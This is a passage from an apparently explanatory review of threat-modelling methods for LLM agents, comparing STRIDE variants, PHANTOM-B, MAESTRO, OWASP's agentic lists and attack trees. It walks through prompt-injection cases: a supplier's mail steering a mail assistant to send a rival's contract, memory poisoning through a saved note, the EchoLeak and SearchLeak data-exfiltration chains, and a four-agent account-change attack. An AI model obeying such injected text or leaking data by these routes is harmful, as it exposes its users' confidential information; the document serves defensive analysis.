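| Prompt injection | no | yes | yes |
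| Sensitive information disclosure | yes | yes | yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | no | no | no |
| Data and model poisoning | yes | yes | yes |
| Improper output handling | no | no | no |
| Excessive agency | no | no | no |
| System prompt leakage | no | no | no |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| Misinformation | no | no | no |
| Unbounded consumption | yes | yes | yes |

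ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn covered the same four of the nine applicable categories, and AIaaS covered three. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say ThreatFinderAI offers the broadest support, which they attribute to its software and AI-specific symbols. However, its lead over ADMIn is small. The processes and flows marked under each category add up to 21 for ThreatFinderAI, 18 for ADMIn and 15 for AIaaS.

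The prompt injection results suggest that the list of threats mattered more than the symbols. AIaaS and ADMIn both use something close to a plain DFD, but ADMIn found prompt injection in all four processes and AIaaS in none. ADMIn's list includes prompt injection, while AIaaS combines STRIDE with attacks from earlier machine learning research, such as tricking a classifier or reconstructing its training data. Using ThreatFinderAI also meant redrawing the system in its notation and translating the results back. These findings fit Shostack's view that teams need more help with "What can go wrong?" than with the drawing.

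The gaps matter more for agents than for the system in the study. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its work requires. All three methods focus on what an attacker can do to the data, the model or its input, and much less on what the model's output can trigger. In the mail assistant, ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI would probably lead an analyst to find the instruction in the supplier's mail, but not necessarily to ask why an assistant that is summarising mail has the right to send contracts. pytm's list includes excessive agency, but Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did not test pytm, and its Agent element appeared after their search.

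Omitting supply-chain threats is harder to excuse, because the company relies on a provider's model. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues recommend that future methods explicitly represent such dependencies, including third-party libraries and packaged software. The inherited capabilities in *Threat Modeling for AI* would be one way to do this.

These results all come from a single system. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues had to judge which OWASP category each threat belonged to, and they left out doubtful matches. Their measure counts categories, so it does not show whether an attacker could carry out the threats or how many false alarms each method raised.

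Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on a six-point scale for seven qualities, including effectiveness and effort. ThreatFinderAI came first on every quality. But the developers had only read a report on the methods, not used them. The report included the coverage results, so their effectiveness scores are not independent evidence. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour, such as relying too heavily on a model's output.

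The developers' comments are more informative than the scores. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and doubted that the team, on its own, would have noticed data leaking through cloud services. To make the methods usable, the developers wanted checklists, short training sessions and a connection to their task-tracking system, all of which a team could have with a plain DFD.

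### When readers already have a sequence diagram

In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a DFD helps people judge threats. They gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and invented threats, and measured how well the students told them apart and how useful they found the diagrams. Students who also had a sequence diagram rated the DFD as more useful, but for them the DFD made no significant difference to how well they told the threats apart.

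This casts further doubt on the developers' ratings of ThreatFinderAI, since people can value a diagram that does not measurably improve their answers. Anyone who proposes a more elaborate DFD also needs to show that the additions help. If the basic diagram adds little for a reader who can already see the order of events, extra shapes and colours may add little too.

The experiment does not settle whether the new symbols are useful. A result without statistical significance does not rule out a small benefit, and students may use diagrams differently from experienced analysts. The students also checked threats that someone else had written down, whereas the new symbols are mainly meant to help find threats. In addition, pytm and ThreatFinderAI use the element type to determine which rules or catalogue entries apply, so it could be valuable even if human readers gained nothing from seeing it.

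A fairer test of the new symbols would give two groups the same agent and the same list of threats, but give only one group the extra element types. I know of no such experiment among the proposals described here. Without one, a team that works by hand would do better to spend its time drawing a sequence diagram of one complete attack, such as the archiving note's path from day 1 to day 8, than redrawing every circle. A team that uses pytm can have both, because the program that defines its LLM and Agent elements also produces a sequence diagram.

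## Threat lists made for language models and agents

On the commercial mail system, the choice of threat list seemed to matter more than the choice of notation. An analyst uses a notation, such as a DFD, to describe one system. A threat list contains questions to ask about any system of a certain kind, so its writers can finish it before seeing the system an analyst will apply it to. STRIDE is a threat list, and the per-element table links its threats to the elements of a DFD.

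Many proposed replacements for STRIDE are also lists. Most include prompt injection, so they can help an analyst who has never heard of it. But a list contains no information about the analyst's own system, so it can't show that an arrow is missing from the diagram. To choose between lists, an analyst needs to know which questions each one adds and what the team must have drawn or written down to answer them.

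### A seventh letter

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six STRIDE categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. It includes prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false text in the agent's context or memory), unsafe tool invocation and reasoning subversion (steering the model towards wrong decisions).

Each of the original letters stands for the failure of a security property, but A stands for a kind of target, so the categories overlap. The theft of the rival's contract belongs under A because of how it happens and under information disclosure because of the harm it does. An analyst can record it under both, as long as it still counts as one threat.

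Bandara and colleagues don't provide a table showing which diagram elements A applies to. In their examples, the attacks occur where the software processes prompts, reasons, stores context and runs tools. For the mail assistant, a team might apply A to the harness, the model, the two tools and the persistent memory, which would raise the number of questions from 84 to 89. Replacing the model with the fixed-rule mail sorter would then change the list, as it does with pytm's LLM element.

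ASTRIDE is also a program that automates the analysis. The user submits a picture of the system. Several vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, each list the threats they detect, and OpenAI's gpt-oss model combines their answers into one threat model. Bandara and colleagues trained and evaluated the vision-language models on about 1,200 software-generated records, each containing a diagram in Mermaid, a text format for drawing diagrams, with labelled threats. They used two thirds of the records for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing, leaving about 200 for testing.

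Bandara and colleagues call the results accurate, but they report no accuracy figure for those 200 records, nor any rate of missed threats or false alarms. Their evidence is training curves and a few worked examples. In one example, a model found only prompt injection in a diagram before training, but also found context poisoning and unsafe tool invocation afterwards. The error on the validation records was up to three times the error on the training records, which they acknowledge as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the models had partly memorised their training examples. Even a good score on synthetic diagrams might show only that the models had learned patterns specific to the software that generated the diagrams.

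### Two methods called STRIDE-AI

Mauri and Damiani published STRIDE-AI in 2021. Bandara and colleagues describe it as a method that starts from assets and identifies threats to machine-learning components, such as datasets and training environments. It suits a company that trains its own models, which the mail assistant's owner doesn't do.

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) uses the same name for a different method, aimed at generative AI, and doesn't cite the earlier method. It keeps STRIDE's six letters but gives each a new meaning.

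| STRIDE category | New meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake model service collects its users' prompts |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants hidden triggers in the training data |
| Repudiation | Provenance loss | Without logs, nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries reconstruct patients' data |
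| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially made inputs use as much computing power as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt talks the model out of its safety rules |

These meanings can't replace the old ones. The new table includes model impersonation and model inversion, but a team that used only that table would miss a stranger who sends mail under a colleague's address or someone who reads the mailbox directly. The team therefore has to go through STRIDE twice, once with each set of meanings.

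Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classify indirect prompt injection under alignment bypass. That category fits the supplier's mail only loosely, because finding and sending a contract is ordinary office work that doesn't require the model to break a safety rule.

The method also adds "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" to the diagram. The analyst maps the data flows, tags these boundaries on them, and checks the six categories at each boundary. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't define the boundaries or explain how to place them. The term probably means a boundary that holds only some of the time, because the control depends on how a model responds. In the mail assistant, the tag would suit an instruction to ignore requests in incoming mail, but not a network rule that blocks internal addresses. A reader of the diagram could then tell which controls usually work and which always apply.

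They tried the method on a chatbot in a sandbox. It ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model, answered questions about a fictional company's products and took customers' mail into its context. The analysis identified that mail as a likely route for indirect injection. They then ran 50 attack prompts three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. After they had stripped markup from retrieved documents and put tags around each mail to mark it as a customer's text, the figure was 15%. For indirect injection alone, it fell from 75% to 10%. (Each type of attack had 30 attempts, so figures such as 75% must be rounded.)

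These numbers measure the two fixes more than the threat list, since a developer who had never seen the list could have made the same changes. They also measure what the chatbot wrote, since an attack counted as successful if the response went outside the chatbot's task, revealed its instructions or contained prohibited content. For the mail assistant, the important result is whether the harness carries out a tool request. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz name the single sandbox test as a main limitation and note that different analysts might give the same threat different risk scores.

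### Eight prompts for the model

Shostack published PHANTOM-B, a list of eight prompts, in July 2026. He adds it to STRIDE for the components around the model. The table lists the prompts as questions about the mail assistant.

| PHANTOM-B prompt | Question about the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Who can get text into the context? |
| Hallucination | What happens if a summary contains a deadline that no mail mentions? |
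| Anthropomorphization | Does the team expect the model to obey a rule because a person would? |
| Non-explainability | Could the company explain why the assistant sent a particular mail? |
| Training issues | Could bad or poisoned training data affect the provider's model? |
| Over-reliance | Which actions follow from the model's output without a check? |
| Missing security engineering | Has the team protected the tools, tokens and mailbox in the usual ways? |
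| Biases | Does the assistant treat some correspondents worse than others? |

Shostack intends these as prompts, not categories. The analyst starts from a general threat and looks for specific instances, without having to classify each one afterwards. This avoids the difficulty of fitting the supplier's mail under a STRIDE heading.

His main example of prompt injection is an expense claim that includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve the occasional expense outside company policy than to argue with her employees. The story contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands would let it through, but it might sway a model that approves expenses.

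Over-reliance matters even more for agents because, as Shostack points out, a model running with a set of credentials can do whatever those credentials allow. In the supplier's case, an analyst who asks about prompt injection will look at the incoming mail, and one who asks about over-reliance will find that nothing checks the model's request before it reaches the mail tool. Adding "never send contracts to outsiders" to the developer's instructions is a tempting but weak fix. It falls under anthropomorphization because it assumes that the model will comply as an employee would.

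Over-reliance is also a risk in threat modelling itself. Shostack describes a student who called a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed. The same risk applies to using the output of a program like ASTRIDE.

PHANTOM-B has no prompt for persistent memory, so an analyst would find the archiving note only by thinking of saved notes as another way for text to enter the context. It also has no separate prompt about whose authority the assistant uses. Those questions would have to come from STRIDE or from the catch-all about missing security engineering. Shostack wrote the list for people who call models, not those who train them, and left out defences because they change faster than the threats. He reports no test of it and recommends that readers try it themselves.

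### Seven layers

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) groups threats by the part of the technology they affect. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, a post for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, Huang (2025) argues that STRIDE is a useful start but doesn't cover attacks on machine learning, the unpredictable behaviour of autonomous agents or the interactions between them.

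The analyst assigns each component to one of seven layers and then goes through the threats for that layer.

| Layer | Parts of the mail assistant | Example of a threat on Huang's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Hosted model | A hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Mailbox, persistent memory | Someone alters stored data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Harness, mail tool, web tool | A software library contains malicious code |
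| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | None drawn | An attacker moves from one server to others |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | None drawn | False monitoring data hides an incident |
| 6. Security and compliance | None drawn | An attacker evades an AI security tool |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | User, correspondent, website | An attacker changes the agent's goal or misuses its tools |

Huang lists 50 threats within the seven layers and five kinds of threat that cross layers: supply-chain attacks, lateral movement from one layer to another, privilege escalation, data leakage and the spread of misaligned goals between agents. In one example, an attacker breaks into a server (layer 4), plants false data in the agent's data store (layer 2) and so corrupts the model's next update (layer 1).

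The method's main benefit is that it helps an analyst notice what a diagram leaves out. The mail assistant's diagram has nothing drawn for three layers, and an analyst who works through the layers will see that the servers, the monitoring and the access rules are missing. Sion and colleagues had criticised DFDs for hiding where each part runs and what it relies on. However, the threats listed under a layer may not fit the system. All seven threats for security and compliance concern AI used as a security tool, so none covers the mail assistant's own permissions.

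A layer shows where a component belongs but not what it connects to. The layers and their threats would stay the same even if the harness never read its notes back, and so would ThreatFinderAI's suggestions.

A layer assignment gives each component a number from 1 to 7, while the data flows are a set of ordered pairs of components. The mail assistant has nine components, so there are 9 × 8 = 72 possible pairs, and it uses 16 of them. The layer numbers would be the same for any other set of pairs.

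The cross-layer threats don't supply the missing connections. The supplier's text starts in layer 7, passes through the mail tool in layer 3 to the mailbox in layer 2, and returns through layer 3 to the model in layer 1. The resulting request goes back to layer 3, and the contract then moves to layer 7. "Data leakage" describes the outcome, but an analyst needs the arrows to trace the route. In his first step, Huang tells the team to define how agents interact, but he provides no notation for recording this.

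The GitHub project agentic-threat-modeling fills this gap by returning to the DFD. Its *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* expands the method to ten phases. The team lists the components, marks the trust boundaries and maps the data flows in the second phase, and starts identifying threats in the sixth. The project also adds seven cross-layer attack patterns, including one for the confused deputy that joins layers 3, 6 and 7. This version of MAESTRO replaces part of STRIDE but still relies on the DFD to represent the system.

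Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review on 22 June, has ten layers in three domains. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), which describes the underlying architecture, names the domains:

- Infrastructure, Intelligence, and Knowledge (layers 1 to 3)
- Agency, Environment, and Execution (layers 4 to 7)
- Governance and Accountability (layers 8 to 10)

Governance, safety, monitoring and identity management now form layers that cut across the rest. Including identity explicitly should help with the questions about delegated authority that the first version's security layer neglected. The new version has ten layers instead of seven, but it records connections no better.

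### OWASP's seventeen threats

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists 17 threats and groups them under six yes-or-no questions. The analyst considers a group only if the answer to its question is yes.

| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the agent decide its own steps? | Goal manipulation, misaligned or deceptive behaviour, untraceable actions |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Memory poisoning, cascading hallucinations |
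| Does it act through tools? | Tool misuse, privilege compromise, resource overload, code attacks, abuse of agent protocols, supply-chain compromise |
| Does it rely on authentication? | Identity spoofing |
| Does it need people to work effectively? | Overwhelmed reviewers, manipulated users |
| Does it consist of several agents? | Poisoned communication, human attacks on multi-agent systems, rogue agents |

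For the mail assistant, the first five answers are yes and the last is no, which leaves 14 threats. If the fixed-rule sorter replaced the model, the first answer would be no.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, a user asks an office assistant with access to mail, files and a calendar to summarise their mail, and instructions hidden in one message make the assistant use its tools to leak data. This attack, which OWASP classes as goal manipulation, is nearly identical to the supplier's trick. In another example, an injected instruction enters the assistant's memory and makes it leak data every time the user returns, as the archiving note could. Of the lists described here, OWASP's makes persistent memory the hardest to overlook, because one of its six questions is about it.

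The headings overlap a good deal. OWASP also uses indirect prompt injection to illustrate tool misuse, identity spoofing, deceptive behaviour and the manipulation of users, so an analyst could record the supplier's mail five times. The yes-or-no answers also miss important differences. The answer about memory is yes both when a stranger's mail can lead to a saved note and when only the user can create one. OWASP explains its threats on generic single-agent and multi-agent diagrams, which a team would have to replace with a diagram of its own system.

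OWASP also has a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026). It is separate from the Top 10 for LLM Applications, the reference list in the industrial comparison. The Cloud Security Alliance uses the agentic list as one source for the controls in its new architecture.

### The supplier's mail in three lists

An analyst who applies ASTRIDE, PHANTOM-B and MAESTRO to the supplier's mail gets a different name for the problem from each, but needs much the same extra information for all three.

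| List | Names for the problem | What the team still has to describe |
|---|---|---|
| ASTRIDE | Prompt injection at the model, unsafe tool invocation at the mail tool | The path from the correspondent to the model and on to the mail tool |
| PHANTOM-B | Prompt injection, over-reliance | Every source of text in the context, and every request the harness carries out unchecked |
| MAESTRO | Goal manipulation and tool misuse in layer 7, data leakage across layers | The connections between components, within and across layers |

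Unlike STRIDE, ASTRIDE and PHANTOM-B name prompt injection. Huang's post on MAESTRO does not name it in any of the layer lists, but lists it later, in a discussion of design patterns, as a threat to conversational agents. An analyst who used only the layers would have to work out for themselves that a sentence in an email can manipulate an agent's goal.

The analyst then has to check whether the attack would work. The DFD shows that the supplier's text can reach the model. The tool's permissions determine whether the assistant can search for contracts and send them. The rules in the harness determine whether the employee has to approve the message first. None of the lists can provide these facts, and two assistants with the same entry for prompt injection may differ on all three.

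### The dispute over MAESTRO

Supporters of MAESTRO mostly use it alongside other methods. Bishop Fox treats it as a complement to STRIDE, using STRIDE for the kinds of threat and MAESTRO's layers for where they may arise. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of TITO, which scans source code for threats and whose developers added MAESTRO to it. TITO already identified data flows and classified threats with a variant of STRIDE. It would report a database query as a possible SQL injection but miss that the query's values had come from a user through a model's tool call, crossing three trust boundaries without checks. The developers say adding MAESTRO changed what the scanner could detect.

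The example shows why a team needs to look at the whole chain. It is weaker evidence for using layers, because a team finds where the values came from by following data flows. Layer labels could then help a reader see that the chain includes a model.

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied MAESTRO to an agent they had built to monitor a computer network. They replayed network traffic to overload the agent and altered the log file it used as memory. The two attacks delayed the agent's updates and increased its computing load. Zambare and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO is workable in practice.

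Zambare and colleagues don't compare the seven-layer method with another, and plain STRIDE covers both attacks, one as denial of service and the other as tampering with a data store. Their results also suggest that the layers are hard to apply consistently. They define the usual seven, but their summary of threats uses others, such as perception, planning and action.

Shostack objects to the effort MAESTRO requires. In a table comparing his own list, PHANTOM-B, with others, he rates the effort of learning MAESTRO as "very high" and of using it as high, and rates PHANTOM-B low on both. He adds that MAESTRO doesn't follow the four questions. These are his own judgements of a competing list, and he marks MAESTRO's level of detail and the uniqueness of its threats as "not evaluated".

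The complaint about learning MAESTRO seems fair. An analyst has to learn most of its 55 entries separately, whereas the 84 questions that STRIDE produces for the mail assistant repeat six ideas. Several of MAESTRO's entries concern marketplaces where agents offer their services, which an office assistant never enters. OWASP chose not to follow MAESTRO in its own guide, partly because a full methodology can deter newcomers. However, agentic-threat-modeling offers a 30-minute version, and its *Overview* acknowledges that MAESTRO is probably excessive for a single model call with no tools or memory.

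The objection about the four questions is weaker. Huang's steps run from breaking the system down, through finding threats and planning responses, to monitoring. They cover the first three questions and some of the fourth under different names. A team used to the four questions could fit the layers under "What can go wrong?"

There is little independent evidence about how well these lists work. The industrial study of July 2026 tested none of them. OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE, but Huang, who created MAESTRO, is a core contributor to OWASP's document. A useful experiment would give several groups of analysts the same diagram but a different list each, then test the attacks they predicted.

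Until someone does this, it is reasonable to choose by how much work each list takes. For the mail assistant, a team could apply STRIDE to the diagram, use PHANTOM-B's eight prompts on the harness and the model, and add memory poisoning from OWASP. It could then go through MAESTRO's layers once to look for servers, logs and access rules missing from the diagram.

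## Attack trees for attacks that take several steps

The lists could help a team find most of the mail assistant's weak points, but they would show each one separately. An attacker usually has to exploit several in a row, and a weakness that looks minor on its own may supply a step the attack needs. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's mail and files.

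### From an incoming mail to a leak

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the findings of Aim Labs, the research team that discovered it. It has five steps:

1. An outsider sends an employee a mail. Its instructions read like an ordinary business request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about their work. Copilot retrieves the mail along with confidential material and puts both into the same context.
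3. The model follows the instructions and writes an answer containing a web address, with some of the confidential material inside the address. Another filter should remove outside links, but it doesn't recognise the form of this one.
4. The address is that of an image, so the employee's software tries to load it as soon as the answer appears. Nobody has to click on anything.
5. The software loads images only from approved sites. One approved Microsoft service fetches outside addresses on request, and it passes the data to the attacker's server.

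Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim Labs published the details in June. The entry for CVE-2025-32711 in GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, lists no known exploitation. The only known attack was Aim Labs' demonstration, although Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

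Copilot could not send mail on its own, so the data leaked when an answer was displayed. The mail assistant might leak data the same way. Its diagram has an arrow carrying answers to the user but none from the user's screen to a website. If the company displays answers in a program that loads images, that second data flow exists and the diagram is missing an arrow for it.

### Why each part could pass its review

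In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) imagines a STRIDE review of a similar assistant. The reviewer examines four parts and finds nothing wrong with any of them.

| Part | What the reviewer confirms |
|---|---|
| Incoming mail | Access to the mailbox requires authentication |
| Retrieval | The software parses and filters what it retrieves |
| Model | Only authorised people can reach the model and its instructions |
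| Tools | The assistant can call only listed tools, with permission checks |

All four findings could be true of a system that is vulnerable to EchoLeak, because none of them covers what a stranger's text can cause three components later. Schneider argues that a team should apply STRIDE to the whole path as well as to each component.

His slides for TROOPERS go further and exaggerate by denying that a bug was involved. GCVE classifies EchoLeak as an injection flaw. The link filter missed one form of link, and a trusted server would fetch any address it received, a familiar weakness called server-side request forgery. A careful reviewer could have found either problem but might have given it a low priority. The gap in the link filter, for example, seems harmless until someone can make the model write a harmful link.

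Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and NIST rated it 7.5, partly because only Microsoft counted harm beyond the component with the flaw.

A similar chain appeared a year later. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, which the security firm Varonis found in Copilot's enterprise search. SearchLeak combined three weaknesses, none of which was enough on its own. A link could carry instructions to the model, the browser displayed the answer before a safeguard had neutralised it, and an approved Bing service fetched outside addresses. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too, and says it has no evidence of malicious use.

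### AND and OR

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach one goal. The goal is at the top, and each branch below it divides into smaller steps. An OR node lists alternatives, any one of which is enough, and an AND node lists conditions that must all hold.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised the idea with the example of a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or tamper with the installation, so the top node is an OR. One way to learn the combination is to overhear it, which is an AND because the thief has to listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination in it.

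Once the tree exists, the analyst gives each lowest step a value and works upwards:

| Value | AND node | OR node |
|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | Possible only if every step is | Possible if any alternative is |
| Attacker's cost | Sum of the steps | Cheapest alternative |
| Probability, if the steps are independent | p₁ × p₂ × … | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… |

The probability rule for OR assumes that the attacker tries every alternative.

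Such a tree lets a team test a countermeasure before paying for it. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay until a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest such attack still costs only $60,000, because the attacker can threaten the person instead.

Shostack's book chapter *Attack Trees* (2014) presents the method as an alternative to STRIDE for finding threats, and as a way to organise threats found by other means. The second use suits agents well because the lists already supply names for the steps. An attack tree can describe a route through one specific system, unlike ThreatFinderAI's attack graphs, which link kinds of asset to known threats.

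### Schneider's five zones

To find the routes, Schneider divides an agent into five zones that follow its loop.

| Zone | What it covers | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Everything that brings text into the context | User's requests, mail, web pages |
| Planning | Interpreting the goal and choosing tools | Hosted model, as called by the harness |
| Tools | Carrying out actions | Mail tool, web tool |
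| Memory | What lasts between steps or sessions | Context, persistent memory |
| Communication between agents | Messages among cooperating agents | None |

His method has eight steps. The team maps its system to the zones, marking data flows and trust boundaries, and lists the ways hostile text could enter each zone. The team then traces a concrete attack from each entry point, asking at every stage what would stop it, and draws the most serious routes as attack trees.

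Next, the team attaches a threat name from OWASP's agentic Top 10 to each node and uses that name to look up controls. A 2026 addition links these names to AIUC-1, an audited security standard for AI agents. The team then tries to defeat its own controls by asking what happens if each one fails or the attacker knows about it.

The last step is to check whether any single session can read confidential data, take in text from outsiders and send information out, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. Schneider advises removing one of the three from any session that combines them. For example, a mail assistant that is only summarising the morning's mail needs access to private data and untrusted messages, but does not need to send anything.

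The zones resemble MAESTRO's layers, but they follow the order in which an agent works, so an analyst can use them to trace an attack step by step. They don't show which components connect to each other, so Schneider still needs the data flows from his first step. His method therefore supplements the DFD.

Gaps in AIUC-1 give a team a reason to keep the tree after an audit. OWASP's comparison found eight areas in which the standard had little or no coverage, and Schneider places them at the boundaries between zones. By his reading of the July 2026 release, the standard still does not require isolating the planner from the component that executes its plans. A team that worked only from the standard could remove this isolation as unnecessary, but with the tree it could see which attack the isolation blocks.

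Schneider developed the method in his own security reviews and sells assessments based on it. He reports no comparison with other methods. He cites a study by Broccia and others in favour of attack trees. It found that practitioners understand and like the notation, but this doesn't show that they find more attacks with it.

### Four agents that follow their protocols

One of Schneider's worked cases is a hypothetical customer-service system with four agents. A customer submits a request that contains hidden instructions to change an account.

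| Agent | Normal job | Part in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Reads customers' messages and routes them | Routes the request with the instructions still in it |
| Knowledge | Retrieves documents and past cases | Adds correct information and passes on the whole context |
| Transaction | Changes accounts and moves money | Makes the change because the request came from another agent in the system |
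| Supervisor | Coordinates, approves and keeps logs | Records the change as legitimate |

Each agent does its job, and the most exposed one ends up instructing the most powerful one. Nobody breaks into an agent or forges a message, so adding digital signatures would confirm only that the triage agent sent its messages.

The slides turn this case into a tree whose top node is an AND with four main conditions:

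- The triage agent processes the attacker's text.
- It forwards that text to the other agents.
- The transaction agent acts on it.
- The supervisor lets the change through.

Several of these conditions have alternatives below them. For example, the text may arrive in the message itself, in an attached file's metadata or in a customer's saved preferences. The third condition is itself an AND of two conditions. The transaction agent must treat the other agents as authoritative, and its planner must be able to call the tools that change accounts directly.

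Because the top node is an AND, the company can stop this attack by making any one condition impossible. Scanning messages for instructions is the weakest choice, since an attacker can hide them in three places and a scanner can miss some wording. Schneider proposes preventing the triage agent from instructing the transaction agent directly, and requiring sensitive changes to be approved by a person who can see the whole chain of messages.

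The supervisor's condition belongs under the AND only if the supervisor can stop a change before it takes effect. A better log would help investigators afterwards but would not make the theft less likely. A team that misread the tree could spend money on the log and think it had blocked the attack.

### A small tree for the mail assistant

Schneider finds that teams struggle most with the goal at the top of the tree, because a vague goal such as "attacker compromises the agent" produces a vague tree. He has them write the goal as a sentence in the voice of an unwanted user. In the running example, the goal could be "As a supplier, I want my rival's contract, so that I can offer a lower price."

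```text
GOAL: a rival's contract reaches the supplier
AND
├─ The supplier's text enters the context
│  OR
│  ├─ in a mail that the assistant reads
│  ├─ on a web page that it fetches
│  └─ in a saved note
├─ The model follows the text
├─ The assistant can read the contract
└─ An outbound path is open
   OR
   ├─ the harness sends mail without approval
   ├─ the web tool fetches any address
   └─ the user's screen loads images from outside
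```

Consider only the branch in which the text arrives in a mail and the contract leaves in a mail. Suppose the assistant reads a hostile mail with probability 0.5 and the model follows it with probability 0.15. The assistant can read the contract and the outbound path is open, so those conditions have probability 1. One attempt then succeeds with probability

0.5 × 0.15 × 1 × 1 = 0.075.

If the supplier sends 20 mails and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

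1 − (1 − 0.075)²⁰ = 1 − 0.925²⁰ ≈ 79%.

The 0.15 could represent a filter that stops 85% of injected instructions, if the model obeys all the rest. A filter that stopped 95% would reduce the chance over 20 mails to about 40%, and one that stopped 99% would reduce it to about 10%. The supplier could respond by sending more mail, which costs almost nothing. Against the 99% filter, about 311 mails would bring the chance back to 79%.

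Suppose the harness refuses every command to send while the assistant is summarising mail. The last factor becomes 0, and so does the whole product, however many mails the supplier sends. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) calls such a defence deterministic because it guarantees that a particular attack will fail. A filter is probabilistic because it only makes success less likely. Microsoft uses both, but designs its systems so that an injection that gets through should still do no harm.

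The zero applies only to that branch. The tree has three outbound paths under an OR, so if the team closes one, the supplier can use another. With the other numbers unchanged, closing two of the three still leaves the chance at 79%. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got around a closed path. Microsoft had restricted where images could come from, and each attack used an approved service that would fetch them from somewhere else.

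Data can also leave by paths that are hard to recognise. Microsoft points out that if an attacker can observe whether an agent calls a tool, an injected instruction can leak one bit of information by controlling whether the agent makes the call.

The company also cannot block outgoing mail if the employee wants the assistant to answer customers. Copilot in Outlook drafts the text, but the user must approve and send it, which Microsoft considers very effective despite the inconvenience. However, approval is also a probabilistic defence, because an employee who reviews dozens of emails a day may get tired and approve a harmful one.

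### How far to trust the 79%

All the inputs to this calculation are illustrative. The TROOPERS slides also use 85% as the share of injections a classifier might block, without citing a measurement. In the memory experiments described earlier, models followed planted text in anywhere from none to all of the trials, depending on the model and the setup.

The assumption of independence matters even more. The 0.15 could mean that each mail has an independent 15% chance of working, or that 15% of wordings always work and the rest never do. In the second case, sending the same mail 20 times adds very little to the attacker's chance of success.

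| What the supplier sends | Chance of success over 20 mails |
|---|---|
| Mails that each have a separate 15% chance of working | 79% |
| One wording, chosen untested, that either always works or never does | 15% |
| One wording that the supplier has already found to work every time | Almost 100% |

In all three cases, the assistant reads each mail with probability 0.5. A single mail has the same chance of success in the first two rows.

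Real attackers are likely to move towards the last row, because they can change their wording after each failure or practise on their own copy of a commercial assistant. More than 800 people took part in a public contest that Microsoft ran to test defences against prompt injection, and they produced over 370,000 prompts. On average, that is hundreds of attempts per person. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies of attacks on agents and found limited testing of defences against attackers who adapt. Complex multi-agent systems and attacks over long periods also received less attention, so a team that wanted probabilities for Schneider's four-agent tree would have little evidence to use. (Baek and colleagues caution that these gaps describe their selection and may not hold for all research.)

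Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can mislead in the same way. The slides also give an example of a guardrail that is meant to keep an agent to its original goal and stops 70% of attacks. If it worked independently of the filter, only 0.15 × 0.3 = 4.5% of injected instructions would get past both, and the chance over 20 mails would fall to about 37%. If the guardrail missed every text that the filter missed, the chance would stay at 79%. Schneider asks for at least two independent controls on every important node, but two programs that judge the same text are unlikely to be independent. The people who built EchoLeak worked on each safeguard until they got past it, so multiplying average failure rates would have greatly underestimated their chance of success.

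The numbers also go out of date. If the provider replaces the hosted model, the new one may follow injected text more or less often, but the harness would still block outgoing mail.

The team could avoid estimating the model's behaviour by following Dehghantanha's advice to assume the worst, marking that node "possible" and using Schneier's simplest values throughout. The tree then shows which attacks would work if the model obeyed the attacker, and which parts of the system would stop the others. Probabilities are still useful for comparing two filters that a team has tested on the same attacks, but they are too uncertain to justify leaving an outbound path open.

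### Forgotten goals and loops

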